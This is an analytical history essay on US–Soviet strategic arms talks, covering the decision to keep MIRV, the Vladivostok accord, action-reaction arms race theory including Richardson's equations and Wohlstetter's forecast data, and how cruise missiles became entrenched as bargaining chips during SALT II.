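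Kieninger thinks the White House designed its offer to satisfy Congress and fail in Vienna, and there is good evidence for this. In another paper in the National Security Archive collection, American officials who studied verification had concluded that the intrusive inspections needed to check a ban on deployment alone were "almost certainly" not negotiable. They favored monitoring related activities instead. John McCloy, who chaired the president's outside advisory committee on arms control, told Nixon in May that US intelligence could monitor a MIRV ban without inspectors. Kissinger's scientific advisers agreed. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that a comprehensive proposal would give the administration a "positive public posture".

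The delegation also tried to repair the offer. One member told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that the delegation asked Washington for permission to add a production ban while keeping the demand for inspections. Washington refused, although the change would have removed the most unequal part of the proposal. In May Smith asked for freer instructions so that he could explore Soviet reactions to changes in the US position, according to *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*, a document collection from the State Department's Office of the Historian. McCloy wrote to Nixon again in June, saying that the offer left the government open to the charge of being unreasonable. He doubted that Washington could negotiate a MIRV ban later if it separated the subject from the rest of the talks.

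### Why Washington kept MIRV

Nixon and Kissinger valued MIRV because it was the part of the arms competition where the United States was ahead and still advancing. According to the 1972 briefing notes, the government had "no ongoing program but MIRV" when it negotiated limits on offensive weapons. It did not intend to build more ICBMs, and its next submarine missile was years away. The Soviets were adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, and Kissinger saw MIRV as the counterweight. Laird said in 1985 that MIRVs were a fairly cheap way to add warheads when many members of Congress were hostile to military spending.

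That advantage helped the administration defend the 1972 Interim Agreement, which let the Soviets keep about 1,600 ICBMs against 1,054 American ones. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the 1,710 American land-based and submarine missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 on the Soviet side. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, also attributes the unequal ceilings to the American lead in warheads, MIRV technology and accuracy. So Washington used MIRV in the bargain without giving it up, accepting fewer missiles because it expected to have more warheads. But the deal looked fair to Americans only as long as the Soviets lacked MIRVs.

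The public case for MIRV relied heavily on the missile defence that the Soviets were building around Moscow, so the Pentagon had an interest in letting that defence survive. In July 1970 Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard told Kissinger that it would be easier to defend MIRV in Congress if the Soviets kept a defence of their capital. Smith and his fellow delegate Harold Brown hoped instead to negotiate a complete ban on missile defences and then use it to argue for a ban on MIRVs. Nixon refused to propose a ban on defences in the summer of 1971, after Semenov had sounded Smith out about one.

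The ABM Treaty then limited Soviet defences to 200 interceptors. Even if each of the 1,710 American missiles had carried only one warhead, and all 200 interceptors had worked perfectly, about 1,500 warheads would have got through. A surprise attack would have left fewer missiles to retaliate with, but it would have had to destroy nearly nine-tenths of the American missiles, including some on submarines at sea, before the interceptors could stop the rest.

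MIRV continued even after the superpowers curtailed the missile defences it was meant to defeat. *Kissinger the Revisionist*, a critical 1987 article in the Los Angeles Times, complained that the program's supporters went on exploiting the technology. In *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016), Krepon argues that the program had always had another purpose. US planners wanted more warheads to match the growing number of Soviet missiles and to target those missiles, a policy known as counterforce. Limiting defences didn't affect that purpose. Krepon also dismisses the idea that the administration kept MIRV as leverage for later talks, noting that neither side traded such weapons during SALT.

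### The Vladivostok ceiling

Kissinger began to seek limits on Soviet MIRVs in 1973, when US leverage was already weak. The Soviets had larger missiles that could carry more warheads, and he warned Nixon that unlimited deployment could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. In May he proposed to Brezhnev that the Soviets not test MIRVs on their land-based missiles while the Interim Agreement lasted, with the United States keeping the MIRVs it had. Brezhnev flatly refused, and Soviet testing started that summer. In August Kissinger privately described the American position as "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

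Accounts differ on Brezhnev's position in the next round of talks, in Moscow in March 1974. Kissinger, in an extract in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, recalled that Brezhnev accepted a small American advantage, with 1,100 MIRVed missiles for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union. Kissinger wanted a much wider gap to make up for the Soviet lead in other categories, and the talks stalled. Kieninger reports that Brezhnev insisted on equal limits. By the end of the month, Kissinger was telling Defense Secretary James Schlesinger that the United States had nothing left to offer the Soviets. He privately considered giving up the B-1 bomber or the Trident submarine, two new American programs, in exchange for Soviet concessions.

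In November 1974 Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, met Brezhnev in Vladivostok. They agreed that each country could have 2,400 strategic missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. Ford needed equal numbers because the Senate had passed a resolution, sponsored by Henry Jackson, insisting on equality in any future agreement, as Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger’s Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. Brezhnev also dropped the Soviet demand for compensation for US nuclear aircraft in Europe. His motives are unclear, though Kieninger suggests he may have wanted to help Ford against American critics of détente.

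The ceiling was high, and it counted missiles rather than warheads. With three warheads on each missile, 1,320 MIRVed missiles would carry 3,960 warheads, and with eight on each, the number the arms control agency had predicted for the SS-9, 10,560. The agreement was only an outline, because the two sides still disagreed about a Soviet bomber and American cruise missiles.

### Could there have been a ban?

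Ten days after Vladivostok, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had considered "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully when SALT began. Krepon, who quotes the briefing, doubts that a lack of thought was the problem. In July 1970 Kissinger had sent Nixon a memo explaining that US land-based missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviets had MIRVs too. In 1979 he told senators that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided developing MIRVs.

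Kieninger calls the decision a self-defeating mistake. Nixon and Kissinger wanted to restore American superiority but underestimated how quickly the Soviets, who began deploying MIRVs in 1974, would follow. The larger Soviet missiles made the competition more dangerous for the United States than it would have been under a ban. According to South Asian Voices' *Review of "The Impact of MIRVs and Counterforce Targeting"*, the Russian specialists Alexei Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin also think the American program pushed Moscow to build its own MIRVs.

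The main objection is that Moscow would never have signed a MIRV ban. The Soviets had not tested a MIRV, so they would have had to accept that the United States knew how to build one and they did not. Their own offer kept their right to test, which suggests that catching up mattered a great deal to them. The CIA had detected the first signs of a Soviet MIRV program in June 1969. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger at the time, agreed that the refusal to ban MIRVs had damaged American security, but he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have pushed both a ban and strict limits on missile defences through the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets to accept them.

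The delegation member who spoke to WGBH, however, said senior Soviet officials had told him they believed their government would have agreed to a test ban, despite the American lead, because its effects would have been worth it. He accepted that Kissinger sincerely believed otherwise. This is one man's account of what Soviet officials expected their leaders to do, and the Politburo never had to decide. Kieninger himself says nobody knows whether the Soviets would have accepted Smith's 1969 package.

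A MIRV ban probably had a better chance in 1969 than in April 1970. By June 1969 the Americans had made only seven test flights, so a halt then would have left them with an unproven weapon and a smaller lead. Every further test made a ban less attractive to Moscow. If the Soviets were too far behind to accept a ban by 1970, that was partly because Nixon had refused a moratorium when the gap was narrower.

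A ban would also have left the United States needing either a freeze on missile numbers or more missiles of its own, because the Soviets already had more ICBMs under construction. Smith's package included a freeze for this reason. A MIRV ban alone would have been a poorer bargain for Washington, and it isn't obvious that the Soviets would have stopped building missiles in return for it.

Nixon and Kissinger could have found out what Moscow would accept, at little risk, by adding a production ban to the April offer. If the Soviets had refused, the United States would have kept MIRV and had a better answer for the 72 senators who voted for a freeze. Nixon and Kissinger's refusal to let the delegation try suggests that they worried more about the Soviets accepting the ban than refusing it.

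## Whether bargaining chips provoke counter-buildups

Nixon and Kissinger kept MIRV because it gave the United States a lead in warheads, but within five years of the first American deployment the Soviets had MIRVs too. Critics of bargaining chips expected any new weapon, whatever its owner hoped to get for it, to provoke a counter-buildup, in which the rival builds forces of its own instead of making concessions. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) quotes Warnke, the former SALT negotiator, who wrote that weapons acquired for bargaining strength would bring "only a comparable response from the other side".

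### The action-reaction argument

McNamara gave the best-known version of the argument that buildups provoke counter-buildups in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, in the speech that announced the Sentinel missile defence. He said that whatever either government intended, a nuclear buildup on one side, or even a realistic prospect of one, would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". He called this the action-reaction phenomenon. His example was a heavy missile defence across the whole United States, which would give the Soviets a strong motive to add enough missiles to cancel it out (U.S. Department of Defense, 1967). He had tried a similar argument on the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit that June. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

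The argument depends on how planners deal with uncertainty. A new weapon takes years to build, so they guess what the rival will have by then and prepare for something worse. McNamara defended this habit in the same speech, published as *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967). By his figures, the US forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of those could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. In 1962 he had told President Kennedy privately that he would buy double the estimated requirement for strategic forces. If Soviet planners did the same, the extra weapons each side bought for safety threatened the other.

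George Rathjens, an MIT scientist who had served on defence advisory panels, argued in *The Dynamics of the Arms Race*, a 1969 Scientific American article, that curbing the race required less uncertainty about the adversary's intentions and capabilities. In a conference paper in *European Security, SALT and U.S.-European Relations* (Barnaby, Haagerup and colleagues, 1972), he argued that missile defences were especially likely to cause trouble. Each side settles every doubt about relative strength in its rival's favour, so it may overreact to the mere prospect of a defence.

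MIRV is good evidence on whether bargaining chips provoke counter-buildups. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969) reports that John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, defended MIRV before a House subcommittee by arguing that Soviet defences might expand or improve. They did not expand. The Soviets had 64 interceptor launchers around Moscow in both 1968 and 1972.

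In 1967, people already disagreed about whether Moscow would respond to missile defence by building more weapons or by bargaining. Some hoped that Sentinel would lead to negotiations. An expert at RAND told Time that a country needed cards to play at the top level, and said, "We were missing a card. This is it." Senator Mansfield feared that a thick defence would set off a new spiral but thought a thin one might be a prelude to talks.

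### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist, had put a similar idea into mathematics between the world wars. He described the arms spending of two countries with a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the yearly arms spending of the first and second countries, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which that spending changes over time, t. The reaction terms, k and l, measure how strongly each country responds to the other's spending. The restraint terms, a and b, measure how strongly the burden of its own spending holds each country back. The terms g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead a country to arm even against an unarmed neighbour, and goodwill makes them negative.

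The race settles if the product of the restraint terms exceeds the product of the reaction terms, that is, if ab > kl. Spending then approaches fixed levels:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

If kl is greater than ab and both countries have grievances, spending grows without limit. In the two invented cases below, both countries start at 100, g and h are both 100, and spending changes once a year.

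| | k and l | a and b | kl | ab | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 100 | 150 | 175 | 188 | settles at 200 |
| Unstable | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 100 | 250 | 475 | 813 | keeps growing |

A bargaining chip can raise spending even in the stable case. Suppose both countries have settled at 200 and the first starts a program it intends to trade away, which raises g from 100 to 130. The second country reacts, the first reacts to that, and they settle at 240 and 220. If the second had stayed at 200, the first would have settled at 230. If the first country later trades the program away, g falls back to 100 and both return to 200. If the program becomes entrenched, spending stays at 240 and 220.

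The equations leave out negotiation, so the second country can't offer a concession instead of spending more. They are useful mainly for showing that a reaction need not lead to a runaway arms race.

### Wohlstetter's 51 predictions

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND, made the most thorough attack on the action-reaction argument. He disputed the claim that American officials always overestimated Soviet forces and then built too much in response. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he compared 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, taken from the defense secretaries' annual reports to Congress, with what the Soviets had deployed by 1972.

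Most of the predictions were too low. The secretaries usually gave a range, and the Soviet total exceeded the middle of it in 49 cases and the top of it in 42. For ICBMs, the middle of the range averaged 67% of the eventual number. Even that figure overstates their accuracy, because many of the missiles they counted were already in place or visibly under construction. Counting only the additions they had to predict, Wohlstetter found that the real increase in ICBMs was about three times the middle estimate.

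He thought officials had projected an American idea onto Moscow by assuming that if a few hundred missiles were enough to destroy American cities, the Soviets would stop there. McNamara said in April 1965 that he saw no sign of the Soviets seeking a force as large as the American one. Between October 1966 and October 1967, the number of operational Soviet ICBM launchers grew from 340 to 720.

Wohlstetter also denied that an overestimate must lead to a buildup, because a large enough threat can make a response look pointless. McNamara himself had rejected a thick missile defence because the Soviets could add missiles to defeat it. Cost is another limit. A 1958 National Planning Association study had imagined the West building half a million missiles to keep up with the Soviets, and Wohlstetter pointed out that these would have cost more than the US national product. He thought, in effect,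 that the restraint terms in Richardson's model were large. In a second article, he added that US strategic spending had been falling since the early 1960s, so the word "race" did not fit.

Wohlstetter's numbers are strong evidence that Americans did not habitually overestimate Soviet launchers, but they don't cover every weapon or period that mattered. An essay in The New York Review of Books during the SALT II debate replied that American experts had usually overestimated the threat, and gave Soviet missile defence as an example. Wohlstetter's predictions begin in 1962, just after the "missile gap", when Americans wrongly expected the Soviets to deploy ICBMs much faster than the United States.

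More importantly, American underestimates do little to explain why the Soviets were building. The United States had put 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos by 1967, so the Soviets, who were far behind, had an obvious reason to catch up. But that doesn't easily explain why they went on to build far more ICBMs than the United States had. Wohlstetter tentatively suggested that Moscow may have expected Washington not to respond. If so, American restraint encouraged the buildup, which is close to the opposite of McNamara's theory.

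### Equality and bargaining chips together

Hayes had a narrower argument about bargaining chips. He accepted that equality could be stable and that bargaining chips could sometimes help produce a deal, but he objected to combining the two. A side that insists on equality can't trade existing weapons for its rival's new program, because it would end up with less. So it has to develop a bargaining chip of its own.

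Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and Washington starts to build 200 more as a bargaining chip. Moscow could offer to scrap 200 old missiles if Washington cancels the new ones, but that would leave it with 800 against 1,000. It starts its own program of 200 instead. The negotiators can now reach one of these results:

- If they cancel both programs, each side has 1,000 missiles, as before.
- If they cancel half of each program, each side has 1,100.
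- If the talks fail, each side has 1,200.

Neither side ends up below 1,000. If the talks fail and both sides start another 200, the best result in the next round is 1,200 and the worst is 1,400.

The sequence assumes that Moscow would have built nothing if Washington hadn't. If Moscow was going to build 200 more anyway, the American program may persuade it to stop at 1,000. Nixon and Kissinger made roughly this argument for using Safeguard to get a freeze on Soviet ICBMs. The sequence also assumes that neither side will accept unequal cuts in weapons it already has, but the Soviets accepted them in the INF Treaty of 1987.

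Setting equal limits did raise the permitted levels in the 1970s. When the two sides signed the ABM Treaty, the Soviets had 64 launchers and the United States had none in operation, although its Grand Forks site was about 90% complete, according to Barnaby and colleagues. The treaty allowed each side 200. The Vladivostok ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed missiles was also far above what the Soviets had. But that ceiling only permitted a buildup, and both countries were still well below it in 1979.

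### The Soviet MIRV program as a test

Although MIRV was not a bargaining chip in the strict sense, it shows how Moscow responded to a major American weapon that the talks left alone. When the two governments signed SALT II in June 1979, they declared these numbers:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs with MIRVs | 550 | 608 |
| Submarine missiles with MIRVs | 496 | 144 |
| Total | 1,046 | 752 |

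The Soviets had gone from no MIRVed missiles to 752 in about five years. Their new ICBMs were also bigger than the American Minuteman III and carried four to ten warheads each, rather than three. At an average of six, the 608 Soviet ICBMs would have carried about 3,650 warheads, compared with 1,650 on the American ICBMs. Estimates of the Soviet strategic arsenal vary, but they generally put it at around 2,000 warheads in 1970 and 6,000 or more in 1980. The United States still had more warheads in total, mainly because of its submarines and bombers.

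The Soviet MIRV program was a counter-buildup if the American program caused it, and the dates only partly settle whether it did. The Soviets were testing clusters of warheads by 1969, and Foster told the House subcommittee he could not rule out that they had a MIRV ready to deploy. They did not test one until 1973.

Accounts of the Soviet program generally date the order to develop the SS-18, the largest of the new missiles, to September 1969. That was nine months before the first American MIRVs went into silos, but a year after the first American MIRV flight test. So the Soviets did not wait to see whether the United States would deploy them, but they may have been responding to the American tests and the debate in Congress, both of which they could follow.

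The Soviets may also have built MIRVs in response to Safeguard, the American missile defence system. Arbatov and Dvorkin, in a chapter reviewed in South Asian Voices, think both countries pursued MIRVs partly to overcome missile defences. If they are right, Safeguard, which was a bargaining chip, helped to provoke the buildup. But the Soviets went ahead with MIRVs even after the ABM Treaty had capped American defences. The reviewer wanted to know whether Soviet leaders decided to deploy MIRVs before their engineers could build them, which would help to separate political motives from technical momentum.

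The Soviets would probably have developed MIRVs eventually, since they had large missiles and were already working on multiple warheads. The American program gave them a strong reason to hurry, but it explains the size of the buildup less well, because the Soviets had preferred big missiles long before MIRVs. In 1969, witnesses on both sides of the debate warned the subcommittee that these big missiles would give Moscow the advantage once both countries had MIRVs.

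### Reactions that help and reactions that hurt

Keith Payne, a co-founder of the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, doubts the idea of action-reaction arms races. Cooper distinguishes this from the view of Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, who argues only that such races are less common and less automatic than people think. Cooper accepts much of the theoretical criticism but still finds "arms race" a useful name for two rivals trying not to fall behind.

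Payne's institute, the National Institute for Public Policy, objects mainly to the policy advice that critics draw from the action-reaction theory. *The “Action Reaction” Arms Race Narrative* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2021) disputes the claim that other countries will hold back if the United States does. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary and a supporter of arms control, reached a similar view from experience. He observed that the Soviets built up when the Americans did, and added, "When we slow down, the Soviets build up." In a panel discussion the institute published (National Institute for Public Policy, 2021), a speaker argued that US programs since the 1960s had been reactions to opponents' weapons and foreign policies. This argument defends the United States against the charge of starting the arms race, but it accepts half of the action-reaction theory,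 that Washington reacts to Moscow.

People who favour bargaining chips have trouble rejecting the theory altogether, because a chip can work only if the rival cares about the weapon enough to change its own plans. If Moscow had ignored American programs, it would have had no reason to make concessions over them. The chip's success depends on whether the rival responds by conceding or by building, and, as Woolf points out, a weaker rival can expand its own forces.

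A rival is more likely to make concessions when a counter-buildup would be expensive or unlikely to work. The Soviets could afford to copy MIRVs, and doing so removed the American lead. Rathjens wrote in 1972 that Moscow would resist any limit that froze it in an inferior position unless the United States made very large concessions. To get a Soviet promise not to build MIRVs, Washington would probably have had to give up its own.

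## Cruise missiles and why chips become entrenched, 1972–1979

The Soviets matched American MIRVs within a few years, but they had no equivalent of the next American weapon, the long-range cruise missile. Kissinger backed it in the early 1970s partly to have something to trade in arms talks. By the time he tried to trade it, the Pentagon had found reasons to keep it.

A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet that carries one warhead. It flies through the atmosphere the whole way, usually close to the ground, and takes around three hours to cover 2,500 kilometres, whereas a ballistic missile arrives within about half an hour. Its slowness makes it a poor weapon for a surprise attack on silos, but it is hard to detect on radar, and one bomber can carry 20 of them.

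Cruise missiles are also hard to limit by treaty. A satellite photograph doesn't show whether a missile has a nuclear or a conventional warhead, or whether it carries fuel for 600 kilometres or 2,500. Any limit the other side could check was therefore likely to restrict conventional missiles too.

### A source of leverage

In 1971 the US Navy began an advanced cruise missile program, which struggled because the missile needed a new submarine to carry it. The program lasted barely two years, according to *The Politics of Naval Innovation*, published by the maritime security think tank CIMSEC. In June 1972, a few weeks after Nixon signed SALT I, the Pentagon proposed a submarine-launched missile for nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union. Its supporters in the Navy also wanted a long-range anti-ship version. They admitted in 1973 that they had no urgent need for it, but said it would add little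 to the cost of the nuclear version.

The usual account is that the Pentagon was losing interest in the nuclear version by mid-1973, and that Kissinger urged William Clements, the deputy defense secretary, to keep it going as leverage for SALT II. Kissinger's staff certainly saw it as leverage. *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, quotes a September 1973 memo in which Philip Odeen and Helmut Sonnenfeldt told him that the greatest American leverage came from three programs already under way: the Trident submarine, the B-1 bomber and the sea-launched cruise missile. They contrasted these with "paper programs" that were only "a gleam in the Pentagon eye".

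Odeen and Sonnenfeldt also complained that officials had not faced the fact that the United States would have to limit some of its real programs to get limits on Soviet ones. The Defense Department refused to curtail any of its programs but was quite willing to add new ones. That February, Defense Secretary Elliot Richardson had asked the Joint Chiefs whether Trident and the B-1 gave the United States enough leverage, and whether the Pentagon could propose another program.

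Richardson's successor, James Schlesinger, doubted that trading individual weapons was the right approach. He told Kissinger in January 1974 that American bargaining power lay in the threat to start a major buildup if the Soviets refused equality. "If they believe it," Kissinger replied. Kissinger expected Congress to cut the defence budget, which gave him a reason to trade the weapons he had. Schlesinger had reason to keep them because he thought Congress had liked every strategic program it had seen.

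### The Pentagon resists, 1974–1976

The Vladivostok accord of November 1974 did not settle how to treat cruise missiles. Under the accord, each air-to-surface missile with a range above 600 kilometres carried on a heavy bomber would count towards the ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers. The United States then argued that this applied only to ballistic missiles. Kissinger seems to have understood it differently at first. According to the U.S. Department of Defense history, he told the National Security Council in December that a 600-kilometre ceiling on air- and sea-launched cruise missiles would protect a shorter-range missile planned for the B-1.

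In August 1975 Ambassador Dobrynin told Kissinger that Moscow could not accept an agreement that gave the United States "11,000 free warheads" on bombers, meaning warheads that would not count towards the 2,400 ceiling. Dobrynin added that the Politburo had hoped to ask the next Communist Party congress for cuts in military spending, but would have to ask for more money for air defences and a Soviet cruise missile if the American program went ahead.

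The Soviets feared the cruise missile, could not quickly copy it and would have found it expensive to defend against, which is what a sponsor of a bargaining chip hopes for. But Pentagon officials took Soviet alarm as evidence that the missile was worth having. Clements boasted that the cruise missile projects "drive them up the wall". Schlesinger told the National Security Council, "We cannot abandon these types of weapons."

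Schlesinger would still accept a cap on range. He wanted 3,000 kilometres for missiles on bombers but would settle for 2,500, and he would accept 1,500 for missiles at sea. He was also prepared to trade 200 sea-launched missiles and 75 American FB-111 bombers against 375 Soviet Backfires. The Soviets insisted that the Backfire, a medium bomber, was not meant for intercontinental use, but American officials feared it could reach the United States on a one-way flight.

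President Ford dismissed Schlesinger in November 1975, and his replacement, Donald Rumsfeld, held similar views. Over the winter officials considered five negotiating positions. The Pentagon supported the three that restricted the Backfire or left cruise missiles for later, and opposed the two that limited cruise missiles but not the Backfire. On 8 January 1976 Ford's advisers chose a version of one of the positions the Pentagon supported. It would count the Backfire under the overall ceiling and, in return, cruise missiles on bombers and surface ships under the MIRV ceiling. Kissinger protested that he had tried every variation for six months and that Brezhnev had already refused to count the Backfire.

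Brezhnev refused again when Kissinger went to Moscow. Kissinger then recommended limiting the Backfire separately in exchange for limits on cruise missiles on surface ships. On 21 January Ford asked Admiral James Holloway, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs, how many of these missiles each ship would carry. Holloway answered, "We have no surface ship SLCM [sea-launched cruise missile] program at this time." He explained that the Pentagon had offered to count these missiles partly to help kill the idea of putting them on ships.

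Ford said he was dumbfounded. If the Navy had no plans for the missiles, limiting them would offset nothing, and the Backfire would be left unlimited. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote to Kissinger that the president had "ranted" about the Pentagon's inconsistency. Ford also said that Rumsfeld and General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, could find the extra defence money themselves when the talks failed.

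The confusion may have been partly accidental. In a recollection published by the Naval Submarine League, Holloway says Brown had agreed to call the Chiefs together to settle a position before the council met. Brown and Rumsfeld then left for a NATO meeting, and Holloway had less than an hour to prepare. But the Pentagon had recommended its position two weeks earlier, so it had time to find out whether the Navy wanted the weapon.

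In February Rumsfeld proposed that the two countries sign an agreement on long-range forces and keep negotiating about the Backfire and cruise missiles under interim limits. Ford thought the Pentagon was being unreasonable but sent the offer, and Brezhnev rejected it in March. SALT II then made no progress for the rest of Ford's term.

### The SALT II protocol

President Carter's first proposals in 1977 also failed, but in May the two governments agreed on a structure that brought back the idea of postponement. *The Selling of SALT*, a 1979 defence of the agreement by Christman, an army officer who had served on the National Security Council staff, describes its three parts. A treaty would last through 1985, a protocol would cover the hardest questions until December 1981, and a statement of principles would guide the next talks. Carter and Brezhnev signed all three in Vienna on 18 June 1979.

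The table shows how the terms for cruise missiles changed.

| Date | Cruise missiles on heavy bombers | Sea- and ground-launched cruise missiles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975, opening US position | Count those with ranges above 3,000 km | No limit proposed at sea | Soviets object |
| January 1976, US | Count under the MIRV ceiling if the Backfire counts under the overall one | Count those on surface ships under the MIRV ceiling | Brezhnev refuses to count the Backfire |
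| February 1976, US | No deployment before 1980 and no tests beyond 2,500 km | The same | Brezhnev rejects it |
| June 1979, SALT II | Count each bomber that carries them (above 600 km) under the 1,320 ceiling | No deployment above 600 km until the end of 1981, but testing allowed | Both sides sign |

The United States gave up very little under the protocol because the missiles it had promised not to deploy were not yet ready. The ground-launched missile did not reach Europe until late 1983, and the nuclear sea-launched version was not ready until about 1984.

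The limit on bombers was more serious, though still generous. The treaty allowed 1,200 MIRVed missiles within the 1,320 ceiling, which left room for 120 bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Existing bombers were limited to 20 of these missiles each, so 120 of them could carry 2,400 warheads while counting as 120 launchers. A country that wanted more of these bombers had to keep fewer MIRVed missiles.

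In return the United States got little on the Backfire. Brezhnev gave Carter a written promise not to raise production above 30 a year or extend the bomber's reach, for example by refuelling it in flight, but the treaty did not count the bomber toward its limits. According to Christman, postponing limits on the sea- and ground-launched missiles was the only way to break the deadlock, because their missions most needed study. Seven years after the program began, the government still had not decided what it wanted them for.

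### How programs gain defenders

By 1977 the bargaining chip was itself a subject of study, and Bresler and Gray (1977) examined its role in the SALT negotiations. Scoville (1977), a former CIA and arms control official, wrote that calling a weapon a bargaining chip had become the most effective way to justify it, particularly if its military value was questionable. He also thought negotiations took so long that technology advanced faster than the controls. This suggests how a program with weak support at first can last until it gains better support.

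Steven Miller, a Harvard arms control specialist, surveyed 25 years of negotiations in *Politics over Promise* (1984) and concluded that domestic obstacles regularly prevented agreements that were possible in substance. An agreement had to get past the Pentagon, the Senate, elections, public opinion and events abroad, so any that survived was bound to be modest. Presidents lost time early in a term reviewing their predecessor's policies and late in a term seeking re-election. Ford put SALT II on hold while Ronald Reagan was challenging him for the 1976 Republican nomination, and later regretted it.

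Miller was writing about treaties in general, and he admitted that outsiders knew little about similar obstacles in Moscow. But his account of American politics helps explain the several ways the cruise missile gained defenders.

Schlesinger gave the National Security Council a list of uses for the sea-launched missile. The United States could use 50 or 60 of them to answer a Soviet move into Iran, or strike Murmansk if the Soviets invaded Norway. With conventional warheads, the missiles could threaten Soviet ships in the Black Sea. Each new use was another reason to resist a limit on range or numbers. The armed services were not always the keenest supporters, however. Pentagon civilians were more enthusiastic than the admirals about putting cruise missiles on surface ships. Holloway said the Navy hadn't thought much about doing so because the missiles were "not that good".

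**Jobs and contracts.** Boeing developed the bomber-launched missile in Washington state, the home of Senator Henry Jackson, whose support the administration thought crucial for any treaty. General Dynamics developed the sea-launched one. The evidence that jobs protected the program is thin. Jackson had supported a strong defence for years, and the missiles were still in development, with far fewer workers than full production would need. In the clashes of 1975–76, officials argued about missions and Soviet bombers. Contracts probably mattered more for programs that had reached production.

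A weapon in development can become more valuable while diplomats are discussing it, as the technology improves and as governments make decisions about other weapons. Christman thought the cruise missile seemed to improve "literally by the month" and had nearly wrecked SALT II. When Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977, he chose to keep the older B-52 bombers and arm them with cruise missiles. After that, giving up the air-launched missile would have meant finding another way for American bombers to get past Soviet air defences.

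West European governments worried that SALT II would restrict a weapon they might want, and Christman says their concerns helped delay the agreement. In 1976 the Pentagon redirected the submarine-launched missile towards use in a European war, and in 1977 it began the ground-launched version that NATO later accepted. Washington could no longer trade these missiles away without considering its obligations to its allies. Christman supported SALT II but argued that the United States should not deny its allies the technology.

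Military leaders can demand new weapons in return for supporting limits on old ones. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and a president opposed by the Joint Chiefs may not find enough votes. President Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but the Chiefs would not support a full ban, and he settled for the 1963 treaty, which still allowed underground tests. In Miller's view, the Chiefs usually endorsed treaties because they had already got what they wanted while the government was deciding its position.

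SALT I is the clearest example. Defense Secretary Laird and the Joint Chiefs made their support fairly explicitly conditional on the administration backing a broad program of new strategic weapons. Laird pressed Congress in 1972 for Trident and the B-1, and the sea-launched cruise missile proposal came in the same weeks. A year later, Odeen and Sonnenfeldt identified these programs as the best American leverage for SALT II. So the government was hoping to trade away weapons it had promised the military in return for accepting SALT I.

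The administration could still present the same programs to Congress as an aid to diplomacy. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that officials requested $1.3 billion to continue speeding up Trident, partly to get the SALT II talks moving. They argued that the new weapons might be even more necessary if the talks failed. This argument supported the spending whatever the Soviets did and gave the Pentagon no reason to plan for giving the weapons up.

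### Did the Pentagon learn the missile's value?

A defender of the Pentagon could reply that the missile was worth more than the agreement. Governments don't know a weapon's value when they start developing it. If testing shows that it works and the rival has no answer to it, it makes sense to refuse to trade it away for small concessions. Calling this entrenchment makes a change of mind sound like a failure. Miller partly agrees, since he says domestic obstacles keep the United States out of bad agreements as well as good ones.

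The cruise missile is a good case for this reply. In the title of a 1977 study, Robert Pfaltzgraff and Jacquelyn Davis asked whether the missile was a bargaining chip or a "defense bargain". They estimated, in a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2010), that the Soviets would have to spend $10–15 billion modernising their air defences against it, and they expected much of that money to come out of Soviet offensive weapons. Dobrynin's complaint to Kissinger about air-defence costs supports the first of these claims. Schlesinger's forecast that conventional cruise missiles would become a major weapon was also right, if a little early. In the 1991 Gulf War the US Navy fired nearly 300 Tomahawk cruise missiles with conventional warheads, many from the surface ships that Holloway had thought unpromising.

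But if the Pentagon was learning, it was not very careful about it. An internal memo in early 1976 faulted the department for not backing its case with detailed quantitative analysis, and said this had weakened its position in Congress and among the officials working on SALT. Rumsfeld was amazed that February when Ford told him limits on cruise missiles carried by smaller aircraft had already been part of a trade for limits on Soviet missile size. His surprise suggests that the department had not been weighing the weapon against the deal.

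The Pentagon also tended to value the cruise missile as if only the United States would have it, as the Americans had done with MIRV. Dobrynin had warned that the American program would push Moscow into building its own, and Soviet long-range cruise missiles entered service around 1984. The result was still not as bad for Washington as the MIRV competition, because the United States had much more use for a conventional cruise missile than the Soviets did.

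Each explanation seems to fit a different version of the missile. The air-launched missile was justified by a specific job, getting American bombers past Soviet air defences, which became more important after 1977. The Pentagon defended the sea-launched missile before the Navy had worked out how to use it. The Soviets had no reason to care which explanation was right, because either way the Americans would not give up the missile for any concession Moscow was willing to make.

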